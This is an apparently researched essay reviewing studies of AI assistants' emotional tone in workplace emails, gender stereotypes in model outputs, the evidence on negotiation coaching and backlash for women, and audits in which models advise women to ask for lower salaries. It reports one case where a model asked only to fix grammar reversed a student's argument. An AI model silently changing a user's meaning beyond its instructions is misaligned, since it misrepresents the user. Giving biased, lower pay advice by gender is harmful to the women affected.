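An assistant also has to recognise a feeling to give sensible advice about it. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, had six models identify the emotion in 5,250 accounts of events from students in 15 countries. The models nearly always recognised joy, but they often mistook anger, disgust and shame for sadness. They did worst on accounts from China and Zambia. Someone angry about losing a promotion may want help challenging the decision, and a model that mistakes the anger for sadness may offer comfort instead. The students wrote their accounts decades ago and the models were of GPT-4o's generation, so current error rates are probably lower.

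### Warm emails and curt ones

Nguyen and colleagues' email game is much closer to office life. Besides refusing the engineer a private office, players had to reconcile two feuding marketers, find out why a veteran engineer was unhappy, and persuade a remote worker with a newborn to return to the office. Before the company rehired an investor's son, they also had to get him to reflect on why he had lost his job.

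The models' emails were nearly all warm as well as formal, whereas some of the players' were very cold. One player told the remote worker, "we are a very rigid company", and said that his childcare problems would make no difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewrite congratulated him on his son, acknowledged how hard it is to balance work and family, and said the manager wanted to discuss "upcoming workplace changes". It scored five points higher for empathy on the seven-point scale. The rewrite is kinder, but the original made it clearer that the company would not accommodate him. An employee who reads that his manager wants to "discuss" something may expect a negotiation.

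The researchers also asked the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 to rewrite models' emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. It failed when given only the instruction. When the prompt also included curt emails written by people, more of its rewrites were curt.

They then measured *perplexity*, or how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model's uncertainty about each word equals that of a choice among ten equally likely words. After Qwen was given examples, its perplexity fell from 39.0 to 10.8 on people's curt emails and from 16.2 to 14.6 on their other emails.

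The curt style seems to be outside Qwen's default rather than beyond its ability, since with examples, Qwen predicted people's curt emails more easily than their ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models still struggle to mimic the style because Qwen's perplexity on its own curt emails was only about 2.4, but a model's own writing is naturally easy for it to predict. A user with good reason to want a blunt email, such as a complaint that a company has ignored three times, may therefore do better to paste in an old blunt email than to ask for bluntness.

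The contrast with human writers is probably exaggerated, though. The players had no real colleagues to offend, and some became annoyed after failing repeatedly. One of their emails is little more than an obscene death threat, so it doesn't represent how most HR officers write. The instructions for the private-office task also specified a "warm, professional email", so the models wrote that way partly because they were told to.

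### Who decided which emails worked

To pass a scenario, a player had to write an email that got the right response from an imaginary colleague. GPT-4o played the colleague, writing both a reply and the colleague's private thoughts in most scenarios, and then judged whether the email had achieved its goal. The marketers, for example, had to be reconciled in their thoughts as well as in their replies.

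Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 passed about twice as often as people, but other models did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both passed 22% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku 28%, compared with 23.5% for people. A warm and formal tone was evidently not enough to pass. Writing longer emails helped, since pass rates fell when the researchers limited the models to the length of human emails. In that comparison, Kimi K2 passed 30% of the time, Qwen 3 14% and people 6%.

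The researchers also had ten models compare emails in pairs and rank them. Weaker models tended to rank direct emails higher, while stronger models ranked subtler ones higher. The researchers call this pattern *emergent tact*, where tact means handling a situation without saying too much or creating trouble for later. In the private-office scenario, some emails reminded the engineer that he would earn more than in his last job. Weaker models judged that this made the refusal more persuasive, but Gemini 3 Flash judged it "slightly condescending".

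Tact is different from warmth here. Under the scoring guide for the scenario with the investor's son, a very soft or apologetic email counts as tactless because it plays down a serious failure. Politeness scores didn't separate the weaker judges from the stronger ones nearly as well as tact scores did.

Some comments by the stronger judges suggest a preference for composure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticized one refusal because its enthusiasm might seem inauthentic, and GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini all found an email to the investor's son too harsh. If assistants write what such judges favor, their emails will be calmer than the gushing ones people associate with chatbots, but no blunter.

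The evidence for emergent tact is modest. The pattern appeared in three of the five scenarios. Among the emails that weaker and stronger judges ranked very differently, those that stronger judges preferred averaged 4.27 for tact on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.84 for those that weaker judges preferred. Even the most capable judges agreed only moderately about which emails passed, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

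The bigger problem is that models did almost all the judging. They played the recipients, decided who passed, ranked the emails and scored their tone and tact. The researchers defined tact using their own judgment, and two people checked the tone scores on only four emails. No employee said how it felt to receive one of these messages. The study is good evidence of what models write and what other models rate highly, but weak evidence that a real engineer would take the refusal well.

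### More emotional words, but less "I"

Writing can have a composed tone without using fewer emotional words. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. They counted words that a standard dictionary links to particular emotions. When the students revised their own essays, the frequency of each kind of emotional word usually changed by less than 5%. In the models' versions, positive words became 37–54% more common, words associated with trust 17–53%, and negative words 24–38%.

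The researchers interpret this as a shift towards optimism, but the models made the essays' language both more positive and more negative, while reducing pronouns by 40–60%. In an invented example, a complaint that says "I'm upset that you cut my section" might become "The removal of this important section was deeply disappointing." Essays about cars may be a poor guide to emails, however. A dictionary count also can't distinguish a writer's feelings from the subject, since any essay about car accidents will contain words for danger.

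AI editing can change the writer's position as well as the tone. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, and dropped "perhaps". In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on AI were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those without access to it. If AI changes complaints in the same way, a calmer version may no longer make clear what was wrong.

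Apple's Writing Tools, which rewrite text on the company's devices, can make a sentence more formal without making the feeling milder. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) includes rewrites of sentences about anger. The "Professional" setting changed "I am feeling grouchy" to "I am experiencing a state of discontent", while the "Friendly" setting produced "I am feeling a little grumpy today". "Professional" also changed "anger" after a phone call to "intense anger". These are only a few sentences, and none were written for a colleague.

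### Beliefs about who is emotional

An assistant's advice about showing emotion might also depend on how emotional it assumes the user is. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) measured such assumptions in six models and four languages. Each model played a hiring manager who had just hired a candidate, and was given only the candidate's sex. It then filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire about the candidate, 400 times for a man and 400 times for a woman in each language.

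The questionnaire's emotionality score covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. It doesn't cover anger. The table shows how much higher the models rated women than men, in standard deviations, beside the gap between women's and men's descriptions of themselves:

| Prompt language | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek | Syn-Pro | HyperCLOVA X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
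| English (people in the US) | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Korean (South Korea) | 0.41 | 2.04 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Japanese (Japan) | 0.47 | 1.72 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Chinese (Hong Kong) | 0.65 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The most extreme result was a gap of 2.04, from Claude in Korean. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen woman would score higher on emotionality than a randomly chosen man about 93% of the time, compared with about 61% for Koreans' descriptions of themselves. The three American models exceeded the human gap in 11 of 12 cases, while the three models aimed at East Asian users fell below it in 10 of 12, so no single correction would suit all six.

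The human figures are not a standard for the models to match, because people were describing themselves while the models were guessing about a stranger, a difference Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Human managers who knew only a candidate's sex might also rely on stereotypes. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a gap look larger when answers vary little, as models' answers often do, but Choi and colleagues report that other ways of calculating the gap gave the same broad pattern.

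The experiment didn't test the advice models give. It is reasonable to worry that a model with these assumptions might reassure an anxious woman and help an anxious man plan what to say, but that needs a separate test.

### American, corporate or a product of training?

The American explanation is weaker than it first seems. If Sanchez-Burks and colleagues are right that Americans try to keep feelings and personal relationships out of work, that could explain the composure but not the warmth. An email about office attendance that begins by congratulating someone on a baby brings personal life into work. Restraint at work isn't only American, since people in Singapore also favored it. When models answered as white Americans, they favored engaging emotions more than white Americans did, at least among friends and family.

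The tone looks more like a corporate norm than a national one. It especially resembles the customer-service rule of smiling and hiding anger, which isn't confined to one country. The models in Nguyen and colleagues' study wrote for an HR department, where a similar tone is normal. But models also leaned towards friendliness when the subject was an exam, so the office setting can't fully explain the tone.

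Training best explains why the tone is so uniform. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found no meaningful difference between models from different countries, and suggest that training on human ratings may reward pleasant, sociable answers. But shared training text could also make models alike, and the researchers did not compare models before and after training on ratings.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) makes that comparison for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It describes patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular emotions and influence what it writes. Training the model to be an assistant weakened the patterns for intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" and strengthened the one for "reflective". It also strengthened the one for "gloomy", which is not a corporate norm. Anthropic suggests that developers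 could add examples of "composed empathy" to the text models learn from, so developers can at least partly choose how composed a model is.

Training doesn't always make models calmer. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that the later training of Google's Gemma models amplified their expressions of distress. All of this evidence concerns how models themselves respond, and an assistant that is calm with a user could still help write a furious letter.

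Most plausibly, developers train assistants to treat users much as a company wants its staff to treat customers, and the assistants then carry this tone into messages they write for those users. No experiment has directly tested whether the tone carries over. If it does, that would matter because customer service and users' own messages call for different display rules. A support agent is expected to hide irritation, but an employee who reports a safety fault for the third time may need the manager to notice the anger.

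## The dispute over confidence coaching for women

Human advisers have spent about fifty years pushing women away from the soft, friendly style that assistants tend to write in. They usually advise women to apologise less, cut softening words and ask for more money. *Confidence coaching* covers advice, training and tools that tell people, mostly women, to speak and act with more self-assurance. The trainer in Women's Agenda is a confidence coach, and an assistant that tells a woman to delete "just" or name a higher figure is also giving confidence coaching. Researchers disagree about whether such coaching is worthwhile.

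### From the therapist's office to the inbox

Assertiveness training began as a treatment for anxiety. In the 1940s and 1950s, behavior therapists such as Andrew Salter and Joseph Wolpe had patients practise saying what they felt, on the theory that it is hard to speak up and be afraid at the same time. Robert Alberti and Michael Emmons brought the method to general readers with *Your Perfect Right* (1970), which distinguished assertive behavior from passive and aggressive behavior. The women's movement adopted the method, and Stanlee Phelps and Nancy Austin published *The Assertive Woman* in 1975. People in assertiveness courses rehearsed situations such as returning faulty goods or refusing an unreasonable request until they could get through them calmly.

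Later versions focused more on careers and self-belief. In *Lean In* (2013), Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, urged women to take a seat at the table, negotiate, and stop scaling back their ambitions before they had to. A year later, the journalists Katty Kay and Claire Shipman argued in "The Confidence Gap", an Atlantic article, that women are less self-assured than men and that confidence matters as much to success as competence does.

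Just Not Sorry, a Gmail plug-in that Cyrus Innovation released at the end of 2015, turned this advice into software. It underlined phrases such as "just", "sorry" and "I think" as if they were spelling mistakes, and explained how each one supposedly weakened the message. Unlike a modern assistant, which can take the rest of the email into account, it worked only from a list, so it couldn't tell an apology for a real mistake from a reflexive one, or a hedge that expressed doubt from one that expressed tact.

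### The case for coaching

Some of the barriers do seem to be behavioral. In *Gender Differences in Negotiations and Labor Market Outcomes*, Cortés, French and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent business graduates of Boston University and found that men were 1.6 times as likely as women to have negotiated the pay for their first job. Those who negotiated raised their earnings by about 12% on average, for both men and women.

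The amount people ask for also matters. Alamaa and Säve-Söderbergh (2025) had participants bargain over the salary for a laboratory job. Women asked for less than men and accommodated the other side more, which made agreement more likely but left them with lower salaries. Among people who opened with similar requests, the gap in results largely disappeared. According to HR Dive, a 2026 study from the research institute RFBerlin found that women changed jobs as often as men when outside offers arose. The researchers therefore attributed the resulting pay gap to how people renegotiated with their employers.

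Practice seems to help as well. *Now, Women Do Ask* (Kray, Kennedy and Lee, 2024) describes a review in which women got worse results than men only among undergraduates who had never negotiated. After a single earlier negotiation, even one in a laboratory, women and men did about equally well. This supports the older training, in which people rehearsed a scene, more than it supports telling women to believe in themselves.

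Another argument for coaching is that it can help a woman before her company changes its policies. A woman who meets her manager about pay on Thursday can't wait for the company to publish its pay scales, but she can practise naming a figure out loud on Wednesday. A coach who helps her do that isn't claiming that the pay scales are fair.

### Who gets the blame

The sociologists Shani Orgad and Rosalind Gill think that coaches do make such a claim, at least by implication. In *Confidence Culture* (2022), they examine messages about self-belief in the workplace, advertising, self-help, relationships and motherhood. They argue that these messages treat unequal pay or a lack of childcare as a defect in the woman's mind that she has to repair. They don't object to women feeling confident, which is partly why the messages are hard to criticise. Because they interpreted books, adverts and apps,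 their work shows what the messages have in common but not what people come to believe after hearing them.

In experiments published in 2018, Jae Yun Kim, Gráinne Fitzsimons and Aaron Kay gave some participants extracts from Sandberg's advice about what women can do for themselves, to read or hear, and gave others material about discrimination and other outside obstacles. Those who got the self-help advice were more likely to think that women had the power to fix gender inequality, and also more likely to hold women responsible for causing and solving it.

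Kray and colleagues found a similar effect with a narrower message, the claim that "women don't ask". People exposed to it endorsed gender stereotypes more strongly, including some unrelated to negotiation. In a separate survey of 449 graduates with managerial experience, those who blamed the pay gap on women's negotiating were more likely to agree with statements such as "Society is set up so that men and women usually get what they deserve." The survey shows only a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who already think society is fair need some explanation for the gap.

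Sandberg's defenders can reply that *Lean In* discusses discrimination and the dislike that successful women face, and that Sandberg expected women who reached the top to change the rules for others. The 2018 experiments used extracts that left out much of this context. But most people who know the book's message know it from extracts, and an assistant's answer is even shorter. The experiments give advisers a good reason not to tell a woman that she is underpaid because she didn't ask for more. They are a weaker reason to withhold help with asking, because the harm came from an explanation of inequality, which a coach can leave out when teaching someone to bargain.

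### The price of asking

The more practical objection is backlash, the penalty for breaking a stereotype. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) notes that backlash can make a woman lose pay or a promotion as well as other people's good opinion. If asking for more money provokes backlash, a coach who considers only the salary overlooks part of what the woman risks by asking.

Hannah Riley Bowles, Linda Babcock and Lei Lai published the best-known evidence in 2007. In their first two experiments, participants read about job candidates who either accepted the pay on offer or tried to negotiate it. Participants penalised women more than men for negotiating. In the third experiment, participants watched the candidates on video. Male participants again penalised women more than men, while female participants penalised everyone who negotiated. In the fourth, participants imagined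 being the candidate. Women were less inclined than men to negotiate when the evaluator was a man, but not when the evaluator was a woman. On this evidence, some women may be reluctant to negotiate because they reasonably expect the other person to react badly.

Later research found that the form of the behavior matters. Williams and Tiedens (2016), in *The subtle suspension of backlash*, combined studies of how people judge others who act dominantly, including many that weren't about gender. Dominance reduced women's likability by 0.19 standard deviations more than men's, a small difference. The difference for hireability was 0.58. Open dominance, such as a direct demand, reduced women's likability by 0.28 more than men's, but subtle dominance, such as eye contact, produced no measurable difference. Dominance affected judgments of competence equally for both sexes.

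According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), the subtle methods include facial expressions, an expansive posture and a different negotiating strategy. Association for Psychological Science's *Leading While Female* adds that Williams and Tiedens see such tactics as a way for women to reach their goals without social penalties, and do not present them as a solution to bias. The tactics are also of limited use in writing, because an email doesn't show posture or facial expressions and a request for $8,000 more is hard to make subtle.

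*Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* is a recent replication of the 2012 experiment in which dominance lowered white women's status but not Black women's. With 1,996 participants, it found that dominance lowered the status of Black women, white women and men. An adviser therefore shouldn't tell a Black woman that she is exempt from the penalty, or assume that a man is.

In *Explaining gender differences in negotiation*, Mazei, Bear and colleagues (2026) closely repeated an influential 2010 experiment. Women again expected harsher judgments than men did, and asked for lower salaries as a result. In the original, this happened only when women negotiated for themselves, but in the replication it also happened when they negotiated for a friend. That weakens the popular coaching tip to imagine you are asking on a friend's behalf. But the experiment measured the backlash women expected, so it can't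 show whether their expectations were accurate.

The best evidence on how employers respond comes from *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities* (Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre, 2026). The researchers hired 493 recruiters and HR professionals in the United States and Canada to advise a software company on final pay packages. Each recruiter reviewed 16 candidates who had received an initial offer of $130,000 and made a counteroffer. The researchers randomly varied whether a résumé had a man's or a woman's name and whether the counteroffer was above the company's target range.

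Recruiters recommended salaries about $14,600 higher for candidates whose counteroffers exceeded the target, with no meaningful difference between men and women. But they also rejected more of these candidates outright, 12.1% compared with 7.7%, and the increase was about three percentage points larger for women.

The gap was larger for promotion prospects. When the company had not advertised its pay range, a high counteroffer raised a man's chance of a recommendation for a senior position by about 16 percentage points and a woman's by about 5. When it had advertised the range, the increases were about 9 points for men and 7 for women. Publishing the range narrowed the gap mainly by reducing the benefit to men, and it did not make women who bargained hard more likely to get a recommendation.

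This differs somewhat from the backlash in the earlier experiments. Recruiters rated men's technical skill, teamwork and initiative more highly when the men asked for higher pay, but gave women no such credit. Among candidates who asked for less, and whose employer had not advertised the pay range, recruiters recommended women for senior positions more often than men. Williams and Tiedens, by contrast, found that dominance hurt women more than men in likability but not in perceived competence. The recruiters' study is closer to a real salary decision, but it covers only one occupation, and the recruiters were outside consultants who would never have to work with the candidates.

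People don't always react negatively to women who bargain, either. PsyPost reports a 2026 study in which people preferred negotiating with women. In *The mitigating effect of desiring status on social backlash against ambitious women*, Mishra and Kray (2022) found that ambitious women met less hostility when they wanted status than when they wanted power. So "women get punished for asking" is too strong as a general rule, because the penalty depends on how much they ask for, who is judging and what the employer has already made public.

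### When it pays to stay out

Women who negotiate usually gain from it, and coaches often conclude that women who don't negotiate are missing out. Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund (2018), in *Knowing When to Ask*, point out that this doesn't follow. The women who negotiate may be the ones with something to gain, in which case pushing other women to negotiate could leave them worse off.

To test this, they ran an experiment with 292 Stanford students, half playing workers and half playing firms. Participants first did a short task, such as adding numbers, and their performance determined how much money they contributed. The computer then paired each worker with a firm and suggested a wage equal to the worker's contribution plus a random adjustment of −$4, −$2, $0 or $2. If the two negotiated, they had three minutes to agree on a wage by anonymous chat. If they failed, the worker received the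 suggested wage minus $5, and the firm also lost $5.

The researchers measured what a worker gained by negotiating:

> profit = final wage − suggested wage

Suppose a worker contributes $15, the firm contributes $25, and the computer suggests a wage of $13. If the worker talks the firm up to $16, the profit is $3. If they settle on $11 to avoid a deadlock, it is −$2, and if they don't agree, it is −$5. In one version of the experiment, workers could skip the negotiation and take the $13, while in the other they always had to negotiate.

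When women could choose whether to negotiate, they did so 66% of the time, gaining money in 74% of those negotiations and losing money in 13%. This success rate doesn't show that they would have benefited from negotiating more. When women always had to negotiate, they made gains no more often than before, while the share of all rounds that ended in a loss rose from 9% to 33%. The women with a choice had mostly been skipping bad opportunities, entering 88% of negotiations when the suggested wage was below their contribution but only 44% when it matched or exceeded it.

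A replication with 398 students at the University of Pittsburgh gave much the same result, and forced negotiation reduced women's average profit by about 50 cents per round. Men didn't benefit from extra negotiation either, and they were no better than women at choosing when to negotiate.

The experiment convincingly shows that the success of women who choose to negotiate is a poor guide to how other women would do if they negotiated. It is weaker evidence that women at work already ask whenever they should. The students knew exactly what they had contributed, what they would get if they walked away and what a deadlock would cost. A woman considering a raise usually knows none of this, and Exley and colleagues accept that she might avoid a profitable negotiation because she underestimates her value. The $5 penalty also matters, because without some possible loss it would always make sense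 to negotiate. But negotiating more didn't help the women in the experiment, even though the anonymous chat protected them from backlash.

The researchers also asked 399 people online whether women should negotiate their salaries more often, or, in another version, whether men should. About 94% said yes for women and 70% for men. Participants could then give up half of a 50-cent bonus to force a stranger to negotiate. About 55% did so when the stranger was a woman and 32% when the stranger was a man, although they knew nothing about the stranger's skills or the wage on offer. An adviser who urges every woman to negotiate without asking about her offer is acting on much the same impulse.

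### Women who ask and still earn less

The idea that women don't ask owes much to Babcock and Sara Laschever's *Women Don't Ask* (2003), which reported that 57% of the men in one group of new MBA graduates had negotiated their pay, but only 7% of the women. An often-cited 2007 laboratory experiment also found that women were less likely than men to ask for more money after playing a word game. Kray and colleagues note that the experimenters knew each participant's sex and also judged whether the participant had asked, so their expectations might have influenced the result. Kray and colleagues know of only one replication, which found no gender difference.

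Kray and colleagues surveyed 990 students who graduated from a leading US business school between 2015 and 2019, and 54% of the women and 44% of the men said they had negotiated their job offers. A nationally representative sample of Americans had guessed 47% for women and 64% for men. Kray and colleagues also reanalysed nine older studies of salary negotiation together with their own data. They estimated that men negotiated more than women in the 1980s, that the gap closed around 1994 and that it had reversed by about 2007.

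Asking more often had not brought women equal pay. In a 2019 survey of 1,939 of the school's alumni, women earned 22% less than men. People who had asked for more tended to earn more, but accounting for this did not change the gender gap. Women were also more likely than men to report having tried and failed to negotiate better pay in their current job. Kray and colleagues suggest that messages such as *Lean In* may have contributed to the rise in asking, in which case the coaching changed women's behavior without closing the pay gap.

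Graduates of a top business school aren't typical workers, and only 22% of the alumni who received the survey answered it. At Boston University, men were still more likely to negotiate. But Kray and colleagues also cite a representative 2013–14 survey of Australian employees, in which women asked as often as men but employers turned women down more often. The old gap seems to have disappeared in some groups and persisted in others, so an adviser can't assume that a particular woman is reluctant to ask.

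Tadjfar and Wang (2025), in *Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do*, suggest why women can bargain as well as men and still end up with less. They studied job offers to graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Among people hired by the same employer for the same kind of job, women's packages were worth 3% less than men's. The gap came entirely from signing bonuses, relocation money and company shares, not base salary.

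Women at MIT negotiated as often as men and won similar percentage increases, but they started from lower first offers. If one graduate is offered a $20,000 bonus and another $19,000, and each negotiates 10% more, the gap grows from $1,000 to $1,100.

Tadjfar and Wang think employers make lower offers to women because they expect their competitors to do so. A company with nothing against women can save money by offering a woman less if it believes her other offers will be poor, so a few companies that discriminate can bring down the offers women get from all the rest. To check whether employers think this way, the researchers showed 480 recruiters identical MBA résumés with a man's or a woman's name. The recruiters predicted the same base salary for both, but about 4% less in bonuses and shares for women. They didn't expect women to negotiate less.

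Harvard Business Review's *Pay Inequality Starts at the Initial Offer* (2026) describes a much larger study of 738,000 first salary offers in the United States. Women's offers averaged 5.5% less than men's after the researchers accounted for the job and the applicant's qualifications. This gap was in salary itself, whereas the MIT gap was not, perhaps because elite recruiters hire many graduates at once on standard salaries. In both cases, the gap existed before the women could respond, confidently or not. Poor bargaining therefore hadn't caused the low first offers, though better bargaining might have recovered some of the money.

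### What happened when researchers encouraged people

The strongest evidence for coaching, or something like it, comes from an experiment with real job seekers. Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025), in *Pushing the Envelope*, recruited technology workers through Levels.fyi, a website that publishes pay data. Some received a short message encouraging them to negotiate. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Most Job Seekers Skip Negotiation — and Pay a High Price*, the message told them that "companies expect you to negotiate" and that they shouldn't feel guilty about it. It also said that 42% of candidates make a counteroffer and that 85% of those get at least some of what they ask for.

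Among people who later received a job offer, the message raised the share who negotiated from 53.7% to 61.0%, and the share whose pay improved from 30.3% to 36.8%. Nearly all the extra attempts seem to have succeeded. The effect was concentrated among people who had underestimated how common or successful negotiation is, which suggests that the facts in the message mattered as well as the encouragement.

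Personal coaching had less effect than the message. The researchers offered other participants a discount of more than 80% on a service that normally cost at least $1,250, and only 2.9% used it. They then recruited a second group from the website's coaching page, where interest was higher. The discount raised the share who hired a coach from 12.2% to 36.2%, but the share who negotiated barely changed, because most of those who wanted a coach would have negotiated anyway. When the researchers described the experiment to 117 academic experts, most predicted that coaching would work better than the message.

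The results for women look more encouraging in both cases. At Boston University, however, Cortés and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They gave business students a short account of how much more often men negotiate and how much negotiation adds to a salary, and followed them up after graduation. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with people who didn't get the message, the discount or the information:

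| Experiment | Outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging message (Cullen and colleagues) | Tried to negotiate | +16.8 | +5.7 |
| | Pay improved | +15.2 | +3.7 |
| Coaching discount, second group (Cullen and colleagues) | Tried to negotiate | +9.9 | −0.2 |
| | Pay improved | +12.5 | −1.2 |
| Information for students (Cortés and colleagues) | Tried to negotiate pay | No clear change | +12 |

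The message clearly helped women in the technology study, but it's less clear that it helped them more than men. Women made up only a fifth of the first group. A difference between men and women as large as the one in negotiation attempts would appear by chance about 14% of the time. None of the coaching results in the table is statistically significant. The paper's revised abstract no longer mentions gender.

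The students' results are also less discouraging for women than they look. Women who had underestimated how often other women negotiate did negotiate more after learning the actual rate, while those who had overestimated it negotiated less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Female students also passed the information on to friends in the comparison group, and the university had recently added a compulsory careers course that covered negotiation. Both would reduce the measured benefit. Meanwhile, about half of the men who negotiated after getting the information failed to improve their offers, compared with a fifth of the men who negotiated without it. The information seems to have led some men into the kind of negotiation that Exley and colleagues warn about.

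Training can also do harm. Cortés and colleagues describe a trial in Thailand in which giving job seekers information about salaries raised their pay. Those who also received negotiation training negotiated more but reported lower earnings. Across these studies, giving people facts about pay and about what others do has worked better than teaching them how to bargain.

### Preparing to ask for a raise

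Almost all of this research concerns new job offers, so it applies less directly to a woman asking her current manager for a raise. Her employer can't withdraw an offer, but she may have no other job to fall back on, and she'll have to keep working with the manager afterwards.

An adviser can honestly tell a woman that asking is normal and often works, but shouldn't promise her the 85% success rate from the encouraging message. In the same experiment, only a little over half of the people who negotiated without seeing the message improved their pay, although the message's phrase "some of what they ask for" may include things other than money. According to UCLA Anderson Review, managers withdraw job offers far less often than candidates fear, but more employers were calling their first offer final by 2025. Cullen and colleagues found that workers see a withdrawn offer as a serious risk. An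 adviser can take that fear seriously while explaining that it's probably exaggerated.

Finding out what the job pays is probably a better use of her time than removing "just" from her email. She should look for a published range and ask colleagues or recruiters about bonuses and shares as well as salary, since the whole gap at MIT was in those extras. If she is already near the top of the range, waiting may be sensible, and nobody should treat it as a lack of courage.

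The request can be plain. She might write, "I'd like to discuss moving my salary to $92,000. I've managed the supplier contracts since March, and the advertised range for that work is $85,000 to $97,000." This gives the manager a figure and two reasons, without an apology or a threat. Bowles and Babcock have also found that women can reduce backlash by explaining why a request is good for the organisation as well as for themselves. That's worth trying if the explanation is true and she is comfortable giving it. The evidence on tentative speech gives her little reason to worry about writing "I think" if that comes naturally to her.

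Advising women on how much to ask for is harder. Chotiputsilp and colleagues used the decisions of recruiters in their study to calculate the counteroffer with the best expected result for a candidate. It was about 12% above the initial offer for women and 20% to 30% above it for men, because a high request reduced a woman's chance of getting the job more. On an offer of $130,000, a woman would ask for about $146,000 and a man for at least $156,000. These figures come from a model of one kind of job and shouldn't become a rule for raises. Still, better data wouldn't solve the adviser's problem, because the lower request may be safer for an individual woman, but if every woman follows that advice, employers will go on expecting women to ask for less.

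## How advice and drafts change with gender

AI assistants tend to suggest lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 requests for help with a job negotiation, changing the candidate's gender but not the qualifications.

Their first study used 6,000 open questions, modelled on what mid-career and senior professionals had asked a negotiation-coaching tool during executive courses. The candidate was a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant, was 35 or 45 years old, and stated that they were a woman or a man. The questions gave few other details, leaving the models to fill in the gaps. The models recommended higher salaries for men in every combination of job and age, by $2,408 on average.

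In the second study, the researchers put 20,000 requests to each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. This time they indicated the candidate's gender with a first name and matching pronouns. All four models gave men higher targets than women, by an average of $5,820.

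That average is a poor guide to any one model. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude. Because each model answered equally often, Claude accounts for about two-thirds of the average, and the other three models have an average gap of roughly $2,500. Born and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the gap, which never varied, than on the average. WXYZ's *Interactive* (2026), a news item about the study, described "very different salary advice" for women and men, which fits Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not Llama.

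The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations of the answers. If the figures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a man would be higher than a randomly chosen answer to a woman between 54% and 65% of the time. So a woman can't check her assistant for bias by asking her question again under a man's name, because a single pair of answers would often show no gap, or one in her favor.

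The models also gave men a wider range to negotiate within. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, while GPT-5.4-mini's spanned $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women. Born and colleagues think this encourages men to consider a broader set of outcomes. The difference may partly result from men's higher targets, though, since a range of plus or minus 15% gets wider as the salary rises.

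The lower figure could be good advice. The best counteroffers that Chotiputsilp and colleagues calculated were also at least $10,000 lower for women than for men, so even Claude's gap isn't absurd. But nothing in the audit suggests that the models' figures accounted for the risk of backlash, and careful estimates of the same risk would be unlikely to produce a tenfold difference between models. A woman who gets only the lower number also can't decide for herself whether the risk is worth taking.

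### Childcare for her, shares for him

Born and colleagues also looked at which terms besides salary the models told people to bring up, because employers increasingly publish pay ranges, which makes an unfair salary easier to spot than an unfair package. They extracted 139,151 mentions of terms from the 6,000 open answers, about 23 per answer, and sorted them into categories.

Standard benefits such as health insurance and pensions came up about equally often for women and men, but others did not. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, 69% of the mentions of parental leave, and 68% of the mentions of mental health support and wellness programs. Advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement, 64% of the mentions of severance pay, and 61% of the mentions of stock options.

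Since half the questions came from each gender, the first figure means childcare came up four times as often for women as for men. But these shares don't show how common a term was overall. A term that appears in only a few dozen answers can have a lopsided split and still matter little to most users.

The second study avoids that problem. Each model ranked the same 25 terms from most to least important for the candidate, and the researchers compared the rankings using odds ratios. Above 1, a term tended to rank higher for women, and below 1, higher for men. The largest differences were:

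| Term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other shares | 0.61 |

If parental leave made the top ten in half of the men's lists, an odds ratio of 2.26 would put it in the top ten in about 69% of the women's. If stock options made the top ten in half of the men's lists, they would make it in about 38% of the women's.

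Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programs showed no clear difference. When a model moves remote work and parental leave up a woman's list, other terms have to move down, so some of the 14 may rank higher for men even if the model doesn't link them to men in particular. That could explain "technology and equipment", which isn't an obviously masculine benefit.

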